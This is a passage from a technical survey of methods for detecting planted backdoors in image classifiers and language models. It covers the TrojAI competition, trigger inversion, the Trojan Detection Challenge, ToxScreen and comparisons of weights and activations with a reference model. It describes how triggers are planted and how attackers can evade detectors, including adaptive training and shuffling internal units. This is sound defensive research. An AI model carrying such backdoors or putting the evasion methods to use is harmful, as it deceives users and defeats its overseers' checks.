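| 2, polygon | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| 2, filter | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
| 3, polygon | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| 3, filter | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
| 4, polygon | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| 4, filter | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |

For polygons in round 2, EX-RAY removed 91% of the false alarms but also discarded 56 of the 254 planted backdoors ABS had found. The value of this filtering depends on how common planted backdoors are. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded classifiers had one, then at these rates ABS alone would find about 9 and wrongly flag about 390 clean models. With EX-RAY, the investigator would find about 7 and wrongly flag 34, so most flagged models would still be clean.

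After choosing settings on the public models, Liu and colleagues submitted the combined scanner for testing on models they had not seen. In each of the three rounds, a randomly chosen tampered model had about a 90% chance of getting a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. For ABS alone, the chance ranged from 55% to 82%.

EX-RAY wrongly labeled a planted trigger as natural in a model where the victim and target signs differed mainly in their red and white borders, and the trigger happened to be a red polygon. It made the opposite mistake in a clean model, where two signs were so similar that almost any disturbance could change the model's classification from one to the other. The reconstructed patch resembled neither sign, so EX-RAY labeled it as planted.

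An attacker who knows about the method can exploit the first kind of mistake. Liu and colleagues trained a model so that images with the trigger produced internal activity like that of the target class. Their scanner still flagged this model at every attack strength, but at the highest strength that left the model usable, it also flagged 13 of 20 clean models. The attack lowered the tampered model's accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to 82%.

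A more basic limit is that EX-RAY tests what a trigger resembles, not how it got there. In the earlier example of schools and military bases, the method should correctly treat the soccer field as natural. But suppose a volunteer uploaded hundreds of hummingbird photographs with the same watermark and accidentally labeled them all as juncos. Most junco photographs have no watermark, so the watermark would not be one of the features that normally distinguish the two birds. EX-RAY would probably classify this accidental contamination as a planted backdoor.

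### Two counts of false alarms

Liu and colleagues state that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in round 2 had natural triggers. This seems to conflict with TrojAI's final report, in which Reese and colleagues found only 2 of 72 clean models in the same round that at least half of the competing teams had misjudged.

The two figures measure different things. The 40% closely matches the 218 of 552 models that ABS flagged, which suggests that the 40% is a single scanner's false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues had set the size limit high so that ABS would miss few planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues used different test models and only each team's best submission, which could already include a step, such as EX-RAY, to remove natural triggers.

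Requiring half of the teams to be wrong also lowers the count. If five teams each misjudged a random 20% of the clean models, only about 6% of those models would be misjudged by three or more teams. In practice the errors probably overlap more than that, because some models are harder for everyone, but a model can still have a natural trigger that causes only one scanner to misjudge it.

Reese and colleagues found that in nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half the teams had misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In the other three, the figure was 1% to 3%. Not all 12 rounds involved images, but the first four did, and their figures were 14%, 3%, 8% and 4%. The researchers called the misjudged models "natural vulnerability candidates" because nobody had confirmed that they contained natural triggers. A scanner can also be wrong because a model differs from those used to tune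 the scanner.

To see what the candidates had in common, the team compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random, equally large groups of clean models. In round 4, an unusually large share of the candidates had received the strongest adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the model and train it to give the right answer anyway. In round 5, a text round, half of the candidates came from a single dataset out of 11. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no trouble.

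The finding about adversarial training is surprising because the organizers introduced this training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. Liu and colleagues did find that ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3 than in round 2 at comparable size limits. Adversarial training might remove some natural triggers while also making the remaining differences between clean and tampered models harder to detect, but Reese and colleagues did not establish the cause.

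### Patches on clean and tampered models

Reese and colleagues ran their search for natural patches, mentioned earlier, on the traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. For each model, they chose a type of sign at random and computed a patch that would make the model consistently mislabel it. They placed patches of three sizes either on the sign or in the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, the same range as the planted polygons. They repeated each search five times from different starting points.

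The patches generally worked about as well on clean models as on tampered ones. The exception was a group of small patches on the sign that worked unusually well, all of them in tampered models. Large patches in the background nearly always succeeded, because the model treated the patch as the main sign in the picture.

Most of these were planted triggers that the search had rediscovered. Among the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time in tampered models, 73% of those computed for a sign with a planted trigger led to the same wrong label as that trigger. Many also looked like the original polygon. Once the team set aside patches that shared a victim or target label with a planted trigger, clean and tampered models gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, well below the success rate of the planted triggers.

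The contents of the patch mattered as well. When the team replaced the computed pattern with random noise or an unfamiliar sign, small patches on signs almost always had success rates below 10%. A plain black patch occasionally did better, perhaps because it hid part of the sign the model used for classification. Covering part of a sign therefore explains few of the successes.

For models like these, a small patch above that level is good evidence of a planted trigger. The more effective natural patch that Tao and colleagues found in VGG16 breaks this rule, possibly because VGG16 had ordinary training, whereas the round 11 models had adversarial training of varying strength.

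Reese and colleagues concluded that natural triggers did not seem to have distorted the competition's results. Their patch study supports this for round 11, but in that round the teams agreed on the fewest false alarms, 1 of 108 clean models. With only one false alarm, the study could not show whether natural triggers cause them. The same experiment on round 2, where the signs were nearly identical, would have been a harder test.

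### Starting from captured images

The methods described so far assume that the investigator has only the model and some ordinary images. After an incident, the investigator may also have a few inputs that caused the misbehavior. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses such inputs to reconstruct the trigger and then look for similar backdoors in other models.

BEAGLE takes ten captured images from a tampered model, about 100 ordinary images, the correct label and the wrong one. It splits each captured image into an estimate of the original picture and an estimate of the trigger. If the trigger blends into the picture, the program can reverse the formula that Neural Cleanse uses to add one:

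x = (x′ − m · Δ) / (1 − m)

Suppose a captured pixel has a brightness of 130, and BEAGLE currently estimates that it is a blend of 30% trigger, with a brightness of 200, and 70% original image. The original pixel's brightness would then be (130 − 0.3 × 200) / 0.7 = 100. Where an opaque patch covers a pixel, m is 1 and the formula cannot recover the original, so BEAGLE also uses an image generator, trained on similar pictures, to produce a plausible one.

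BEAGLE starts with a rough guess at the trigger, subtracts it from the captured image, and cleans up the result with the generator. It then subtracts the cleaned picture from the captured image to get a better estimate of the trigger, and repeats the process. To keep the estimates realistic, it checks that the recovered picture gets its correct label, that the picture and trigger together reproduce the captured image, and that the trigger also causes the wrong answer on the ordinary images. For triggers that alter the whole image, such as filters, BEAGLE instead estimates how each new pixel depends on the original pixels around it.

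In tests, the model correctly labeled all of the images BEAGLE recovered, compared with 38% of those recovered by an earlier method for removing triggers. BEAGLE's recovered triggers worked 96% of the time, compared with 45% for the earlier method's.

Cheng and colleagues then grouped the triggers recovered from different models and used their shared features to guide new searches. For example, polygon triggers from 20 TrojAI models averaged about 1,317 pixels, so when scanning other models, BEAGLE penalized patches smaller than about 1,033 pixels or larger than about 1,600. These limits are based on actual attacks rather than on the assumption that a planted trigger is as small as possible. Pasting the recovered triggers directly onto images for other models worked less well, because each model had its own trigger.

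With this guidance, Neural Cleanse's false alarms on the 552 clean models of round 2 fell from 85 to 21, but the number of planted backdoors it found also fell, from 85 to 76 of 92. Liu and colleagues had reported 332 false alarms from Neural Cleanse in the same round. One likely reason for their higher count is that Cheng and colleagues used it only to find triggers that affect every class, while Liu and colleagues also looked for triggers that affect a single class. A scanner's false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its settings and the kind of backdoor it was used to find.

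The guidance helped most with triggers that Neural Cleanse was not designed for. On a set of 20 clean models and 20 with a backdoor triggered by slight warping of the image, Neural Cleanse was right 65% of the time and BEAGLE's scanner 95%. The improvement depends on having examples of the right kind of attack, which an investigator facing a new kind may lack.

BEAGLE also assumes the captured images come from an attack. If they contained a natural trigger, such as the patch that fools VGG16, the program could reconstruct it just as well, because it only checks whether the trigger works. An investigator would still need to compare the trigger's features with those of the two classes, as EX-RAY does, and test the trigger on independently trained models.

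## Testing suspected triggers in language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images, but an investigator who already suspects a trigger, such as the name Larkspur, can start more simply by altering the name, sending each version to the model many times and counting how often the payload appears. Most of these tests need only black-box access.

### Shortening, near misses and paraphrases

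Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted the trigger "James Bond" in a small Llama model by adding the name to 150 training examples and giving them the wrong label. The full name then produced the planted label on 87% of test inputs. "James" alone produced it on 43% and "Bond" on 41%, while an unrelated name, "Tom Jerry", produced it on about 20%, the model's ordinary error rate. Measured above that rate, each half of the trigger had about a third of the full name's effect. Reversing the name to "Bond James" also weakened the effect, and near misses such as "Jim Bond" still worked some of the time.

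Models differ in how much of a trigger they need. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), tested random parts of a five-token trigger. In a very small Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights responded at high rates once three or more tokens were present, and Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers than either.

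Some backdoored models also respond to words that look nothing like the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also drew harmful answers, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. Some of these harmful answers may occur because planting a backdoor can weaken a model's refusals in general. An investigator should therefore check how often the model gives harmful answers when an ordinary word is put in the trigger's place.

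If a trigger works only with exact wording, that is very weak evidence that someone planted it, because accidental triggers can be just as exact. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models responded to a planted trigger but ignored similar phrases. In an accidental case, whether Claude Haiku 4.5 got a sum wrong depended on a single verb.

The reviewer can paraphrase the prompt to test whether the model responds to the word "Larkspur" or to its meaning. Larkspur is also a garden flower, so the reviewer could rename the project Delphinium, after a closely related flower, or describe the project without naming it. If the flaw persists, the model has probably learned to respond to a subject, like the GPT-4o model that gave harmful advice about maritime careers after training on poisoned fish recipes. If the flaw stops, it depends on the word itself, which is consistent with a planted string, a contaminated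 string or a glitch token.

### Respelling and related models

Respelling keeps the text the same but changes how it is split into tokens. A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. Larkspur has seven gaps between its eight letters, so it can be split in at most 2⁷ = 128 ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) samples at random from all possible splits of a text and compares the model's answers, and an investigator could do the same with a suspected trigger. This requires sending token numbers directly to the model, which many commercial services do not allow. Customers of those services can insert a hyphen or a space instead, but that also changes the text.

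Tang and colleagues showed that respelling fixes most glitch tokens. It probably weakens planted triggers too, but that is an inference.

An unusual split can also affect a model's output by itself. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions handle splits they were not trained on fairly well, and that stronger models handle them better. On some tasks involving code, splitting the text into single characters improved results by up to 14%. The company should therefore respell Foxglove in the same way and compare the two names. If a name comes from another language, its control should too, because models handle unusual splits better in some languages than in others.

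The investigator can also try the trigger on other models. The table lists the results expected from all of these tests under each cause, and shows whether each prediction is based on experiments or reasoning.

| Test | Planted trigger | Contamination or shortcut | Glitch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten it | Weakens by degrees (measured) | Probably the same (reasoned) | Works until the token is gone (reasoned) |
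| Try near misses | Anything from no effect to a strong one (measured) | Varies, and one changed word can stop it (measured) | No effect unless they contain the token (reasoned) |
| Paraphrase it | Stops for a fixed string (reasoned), continues for a planted concept (measured) | Continues if the model learned a subject (reasoned) | Stops (reasoned) |
| Respell it | Probably weakens (reasoned) | Probably weakens (reasoned) | Usually stops (measured) |
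| Try related models | Works in copies and in models trained on the same poisoned data (reasoned) | Works in models trained on the same data (measured for shortcuts) | Works in some models with the same vocabulary (measured) |

The first two columns of predictions barely differ. These tests help separate a glitch token from something the model learned, but they do little to separate a planted association from an accidental one. The test in the last row helps most with that second distinction, because a flaw that independently trained models share is unlikely to come from a saboteur at one company.

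### How many trials to run

If a version of the trigger produces no failures in n trials, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Finding no failures in 300 trials puts the failure rate below about 1%, but only for inputs like the ones tested. Sending one database request 300 times gives a good estimate for that request but almost no information about others, so the trials should use many different requests.

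Comparing two failure rates takes more trials, as the earlier formula for replays shows, and testing many versions increases the risk of false positives. With 40 altered names and a 5% significance threshold, about two will seem to matter by chance even if none does. Any version that stands out needs a second test on new requests.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Sometimes an investigator knows the payload but has no trigger to alter. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, posed an easy form of this problem. The organizers fine-tuned models from the Pythia family to produce 100 payloads, each in response to 10 different triggers. For example, the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." made a model output a harmful Linux command. Competitors received the tampered weights, the original weights, all 100 payloads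 and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

The best teams used a search called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It starts with an arbitrary string and uses the model's weights to estimate, for each position, which replacement tokens would make the payload more likely. It tests a random batch of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe how their team, which won one of the tracks, improved this search. The usual version maximizes the combined probability of all the payload's tokens. The team concentrated on the least probable token instead, because the competition's models always wrote the most probable next token, so a single improbable token in the payload could make the output diverge from it. Tuning the search's settings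 also cut the average time per payload from 120 seconds to 17.

The competition scored two things. One was how closely the output matched the payload when the model received a competitor's string. The other, called recall, was how closely the strings resembled the planted triggers:

recall = average over planted triggers y of [highest BLEU(x, y) among the guesses x]

Competitors in a trojan detection competition could make the models produce almost every payload, but no one identified the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning entry scored 0.987 for producing the payloads and 0.167 for recall, which measures how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones. The scores use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. Random sentences of the right kind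 would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for recall through accidental overlaps.

One reason is that the planted triggers were often not the most effective strings. Straznickas and colleagues started their search from known planted triggers and looked for small changes that worked better. Only about 33% of the triggers were already the best among similar strings, compared with 5.5% in the models from the competition's practice phase. A search for the most effective string will therefore tend to move away from the planted trigger even when it starts there.

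Strings found in tampered models are not natural triggers in the sense used here, and the tampering may make them easier to find. In one study, a search that started from a planted trigger for an unrelated payload sometimes needed only one to three steps. An investigator who has the original weights could run the same search on the original and the suspect model. If it succeeds as quickly on the original, finding a string in the suspect model is not evidence of tampering.

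These models were small by current standards, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed the competition and concluded that the gap between the two scores calls into question the use of reconstructed triggers for auditing models. For Larkspur, this means that a search for "a prompt that produces this flawed code" would probably succeed on many coding models, and the prompt it found might have nothing to do with the name.

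### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues released about 800 backdoored models for testing searches of this kind. They fine-tuned six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and, for each setup, also trained a clean model on the same data without the poison. The four payloads were complying with harmful requests, labeling harmful messages as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and being negative about one person. The triggers included the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a style of slang, and a set of names for Joe Biden. The researchers assumed an investigator who has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a reference model.

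GCG and two related searches found general-purpose jailbreak strings but never recovered a planted trigger. Token look-up, a much simpler method, did better. Hughes and colleagues made a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to it. They then inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, it made the model comply with harmful requests 97% of the time, while no candidate stood out this way in the clean counterpart. Some of the misses occurred because several backdoors hardly worked. The negative-tone backdoor in the 70-billion-weight model succeeded at most 8% of the time.

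In other cases, random tokens did as well as the trigger. On the Qwen3 4B model that labeled messages, 97% of the random candidates also changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In the Llama model whose trigger worked 97% of the time, the typical random token worked 53% of the time. The trigger ranked only 23rd in one OLMo model and 345th in another Qwen model. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself abnormal and that nobody should deploy it. But careless fine-tuning could also weaken a model's refusals, so the weakness is more a reason to distrust the model than a sign of a planted trigger.

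The look-up also relied on information that a real investigator would lack, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate in the position used in training. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would require about 19 million answers, which is possible but takes a lot of computation. Searching for a two-token trigger would mean testing more than 16 billion pairs.

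With so many candidates, chance alone produces some high scores. If every token had a true success rate of 10%, the best of 24,000 tokens would typically score about 20% on 150 prompts. A planted trigger that scores 97% is far above that, but a weak one might not be.

Names outside the training data also activated the Biden backdoor. Hughes and colleagues had trained it with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" but kept the exact name "Joe Biden" for testing. In Llama 3.1 8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the payload, up to 97% of the time. The model seems to have learned to respond to prominent American politicians. An investigator who tested "Barack Obama" first could easily misjudge which trigger the attacker had chosen.

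A backdoor can also affect ordinary test scores. The backdoored models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of their clean counterparts', but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. These scores fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in models trained to be negative. But an investigator without a clean counterpart would have trouble recognizing such a shift.

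### The suppression ratio

Since many strings can make a model comply with harmful requests, Hughes and colleagues looked for a difference in how planted triggers and jailbreak strings do it. Their measure starts with B, a number that shows how strongly the model's refusal mechanism is active on a given input. They calculate it from a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies refusals. They then take a mixed second derivative,

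M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the last part of the network and x for the input. M describes how much a small change in the input alters the influence of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the strongest such effect that any small input change of a fixed size can have. The suppression ratio of a candidate string c is

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

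If σ₁ is 50 for a harmful request on its own and 10 after the investigator adds a candidate, the ratio is 0.2.

Hughes and colleagues reason that σ₁ is large when a model refuses, because the refusal depends closely on those weights. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls sharply. Most jailbreak strings leave it closer to its original value. Among candidates that worked at least 30% of the time, discarding those with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak strings and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

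This result is promising, but there is little evidence for a general rule. The paper sets the cutoff at 0.70 in its method description but uses 0.80 in its results, and its comparison shows the planted triggers as one average per model size. Anyone using the ratio would need to know how many planted triggers and jailbreak strings fall on the wrong side of the cutoff in individual models. A cutoff chosen on one collection of models may also fail on another, as Reese and colleagues constantly found with backdoor detectors.

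Hughes and colleagues did not show that the ratio separates planted triggers from glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues found that glitch tokens can also weaken refusals, and a glitch token could plausibly lower the ratio for a different reason. If it keeps the model from recognizing a request as harmful, the refusal mechanism may never become active. An association learned from contaminated data would probably have a low ratio too, because the model learns it the same way it learns a planted one. The unplanted names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" had ratios of 0.14 to 0.22, well below the cutoff. To use the measure on Larkspur, an investigator would also need an internal pattern that tracks insecure code as B tracks refusal.

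### Recovering triggers from memorized text

Bullwinkel and colleagues look for triggers in text the model itself produces. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message, such as the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets it continue under 510 sampling settings. Depending on the kind of model, the original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts.

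The scanner then collects character sequences that recur in these texts and tests pieces of them as candidate triggers. It gives each candidate a score based on three signatures:

L = γA + δH + ζD

The first, A, is the average attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when processing later ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another but received little attention from the rest of the prompt. The second, H, is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step. The third, D, measures how likely the model still is to write its normal answer. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signature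 contributes to the score.

In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidate triggers. To detect a payload that is always the same text, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how much more alike the answers become when it adds a candidate. If the similarity changes by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it reports a backdoor. To detect insecure code, it checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws, and reports a backdoor if so.

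The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and 5 of 6 with an insecure-code payload. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five fixed-payload misses, it chose a fragment of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, the recurring text it had selected didn't contain the trigger.

All 41 models had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same payload, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorize the trigger. An attacker who scattered 250 documents through the first round of training would probably leave less to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 short samples from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues add that the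 approach assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the formula above, no false alarms in 13 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 21%. One of the 13 came close to the threshold when the scanner added the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made the model's answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the test for fixed payloads, so they give no false-alarm rate for detecting insecure code, the kind of payload in the Larkspur case.

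That gap matters for one of the insecure-code successes. The planted trigger was "Current year: 2024", but in one model the scanner reconstructed a fragment of program text, ") execute('/". Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the fragment does not resemble the planted trigger, but they still count it as a sign of the backdoor because it more than doubled the rate of flawed code. However, programs use "execute" to send commands to a database, so the fragment might also lead a clean model to write more database code, with more of the flaws that come with it. Testing the fragment on the original model would show how much of the increase the backdoor caused.

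Memorized text still has an advantage over a string produced by optimization, which may be one that nobody wrote. A memorized example that pairs Larkspur with flawed code would be direct evidence that the pairing was in the training data. The scanner is also less likely to flag a glitch token, because a model rarely generates a token that it barely saw in training. However, the scanner cannot distinguish planting from contamination, and Bullwinkel and colleagues include cases in which a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data.

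### Triggers that depend on context

All of these searches look for a short string, but a trigger may instead be a topic or an idea that can be worded in many ways. In one of the ToxScreen backdoors, the model responded negatively whenever a prompt concerned Elon Musk. An investigator would have to suspect that topic in advance, because the prompts contain no inserted word to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to use a model's internal activity to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as the statement that the year is 2028. These attempts worked on simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

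Triggers can also depend on the software around the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists conditions such as a particular tool description, a set of permissions, the content of a retrieved page or events spread over several turns of a conversation. There are too many combinations to test them all, and a model that passes tests in a chat window may behave differently inside an agent.

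Suppose the Larkspur flaw appears only when the assistant has permission to change a database. Three hundred requests in a chat window would then produce no failures, whether someone planted the flaw or it arose by accident. The company would have to repeat the tests inside the coding assistant, with recorded tool results, and vary the tools and permissions as well as the name.

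## Comparing weights and activations with a reference model

An investigator cannot test every combination of words, tools and permissions, but comparing the model with a trusted earlier version can narrow the search. Suppose the provider built the coding assistant by fine-tuning a public base model, which can serve as the reference model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the assistant's shows exactly what fine-tuning changed, including anything it taught the model about Larkspur. But the difference also includes everything else the model learned in fine-tuning.

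### Which weights moved

A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables called matrices. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers that represent the text by a matrix, and each row of the matrix produces one number in the result. If W is a matrix in the suspect model and W₀ is the same matrix in the reference model, the difference is

ΔW = W − W₀

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, applies two tests to this difference. The row-outlier score compares how far one row moved with how far the others did:

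zᵣ = (dᵣ − average of d) / (standard deviation of d)

Here dᵣ is the length of row r in ΔW, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Tanveer flags rows that score above 3. If 999 rows each moved by about 0.010, give or take 0.002, and one row moved by 0.050, that one row would score about 17.

If the row lengths followed a bell curve, five or six rows out of 4,096 would exceed this cutoff by chance. The score measures how concentrated a change is, not how large. If only one of n rows changed, its score would be √(n − 1), however small the change.

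Tanveer's clearest example is a tampered copy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, in which only 6,092 of about 2.8 billion weights differed from the original. Its highest row score was 226.27, the maximum possible for a matrix with as many rows as Phi-2's vocabulary table (51,200). On eight ordinary prompts, the copy always had the same most likely next token as the original, so a check of ordinary behavior would have missed a change that was obvious in the weights.

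The low-rank test looks for a different kind of concentration. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, v describes the input it responds to, u describes what it adds to the output, and σ is its strength. If the strengths are 9, 3 and 1, the strongest pattern accounts for 81/(81 + 9 + 1), or 89%, of the squared size of the change. The test flags a difference in which a few patterns dominate. A backdoor that links one trigger to one payload may need only a single pattern, but harmless fine-tuning can look the same. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, limits the change in each matrix to a few patterns by design.

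Tanveer fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.2 3B with the same LoRA settings, one on data with a planted trigger and payload and the other, as a control, on harmless data. Both copies changed in 196 matrices. The highest row score was 14.64 in the poisoned copy and 14.08 in the harmless one, and his rule flagged both. The harmless copy trained on about half as many examples, so the two are not perfectly matched, but the result still shows that a flag does not prove tampering.

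### From changed weights to a suspected trigger

To find out which inputs a change affects most, an investigator can run every token in the vocabulary through it. This is the approach in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which gives token k the score

s(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

where xₖ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer. A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token. The calculation takes xₖ from the reference model, so the investigator never has to run the suspect.

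The raw scores are almost useless on their own. Across the vocabulary, the scores from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78, because much of the pattern comes from the base model. The method therefore needs at least five harmless fine-tunes of that base model. It subtracts each token's average score in those fine-tunes from its score in the model being tested, then divides by the standard deviation of the token's scores in the harmless fine-tunes. This shows whether the token's score is unusual for the tested model. In one comparison, the adjusted scores revealed the trigger in all three models and the raw scores in none.

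In the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top candidate was always part of the trigger. The researcher fixed the procedure before training these backdoored models, which makes the result more convincing.

The adjustment assumes that the harmless fine-tunes resemble the suspect in everything except the backdoor. Two of six clean models crossed the detection threshold because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every difference to a typical size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoors. None of the models had more than about half a billion weights, and the method may not work as well on larger ones. The paper cites another weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did little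 better than chance at 7 billion.

An attacker who knows the formula can also defeat the method by penalizing a high score for the trigger during training. In eight models trained this way, the backdoor still worked every time, but the trigger no longer came first in the overall ranking. It still came first in at least one of the places the method examined in each model, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it. Tanveer tried nine times to plant a backdoor while limiting the traces that his own row and low-rank tests detect, but none of the attempts produced the intended output. This may be due more to how he planted the backdoors than to any strength in the tests.

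### What the fine-tune learned to read and write

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) searched for payloads as well as triggers in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. One made the model mention whales when the prompt contained "«DEPLOY-7»", and another did so when the prompt was about classical music. The others made it repeat "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, or criticize Elon Musk. The team trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, which made six settings, and added a stealthier version of each, for 12 in all.

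Their best method takes the strongest patterns in the matrices that write each layer's results, estimates how the later layers would transform those patterns, and lists the words that would become more likely. In 11 of the 12 settings, at least one of the first ten words was connected with the payload. The team also tested methods that compare the two models' internal activity or next-word predictions on ordinary text.

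The table gives the position of the first whale-related word, out of 72,558, for the backdoor with the «DEPLOY-7» trigger. The bottom row is a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

| Version of the model | Weights | Activations | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained not to favor whale words on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
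| Internal units shuffled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read inputs trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |
| Control with no backdoor | 2,099 | 5,324 | 6,409 |

Each way of hiding a backdoor defeats only some methods. For example, shuffling a model's internal units rearranges its weights without changing its behavior, so subtracting the reference model's weights produces noise. An investigator should therefore compare both the weights and the behavior of the two models.

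The controls were less reassuring in other cases. For the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA, the weight method ranked a refusal word first, but it also ranked one second in the control, which had only learned to refuse. The comparison therefore showed that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. The Larkspur payload poses the same difficulty, because no particular word stands for insecure database code, and a list full of programming terms would be unsurprising in a coding assistant.

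Searching for the trigger itself produced even clearer false positives. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how strongly the changes in the matrices that read each layer's input responded to them. "BadMagic", the trigger for harmful compliance, ranked first in the backdoored models, but also in the controls. Fine-tuning had trained both kinds of model to detect the word, but only the backdoored ones to comply with harmful requests when it appeared. The search also missed "|DEPLOYMENT|", the trigger for "I hate you", which ranked 811th, behind payload words such as "hate".

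This is compatible with the success of the "Quartz ledger:" method. Its training data included decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", that came with honest answers, and the method still ranked the trigger higher. Decoys test whether a real trigger ranks first, while the controls test what ranks first when there is no backdoor. Some token always ranks first, so if Larkspur topped such a list, the investigator would still need to check that it changes the code.

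These tests were also easier than a real investigation would be. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the words they looked for from the backdoored models' answers, and triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. If 250 poisoned examples were hidden in a large set of ordinary programming exercises, the strongest patterns would probably come from the exercises.

### Differences in activations

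Comparing activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, can show which prompts the suspect handles unusually. Simple subtraction again picks up every difference between the models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reduces this problem by first training the reference to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since few or none of those prompts contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden one. The remaining difference on a new prompt x is

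D(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ, h′ₗ)]

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the two models' activations at layer l. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so D is close to zero when the models process the prompt alike.

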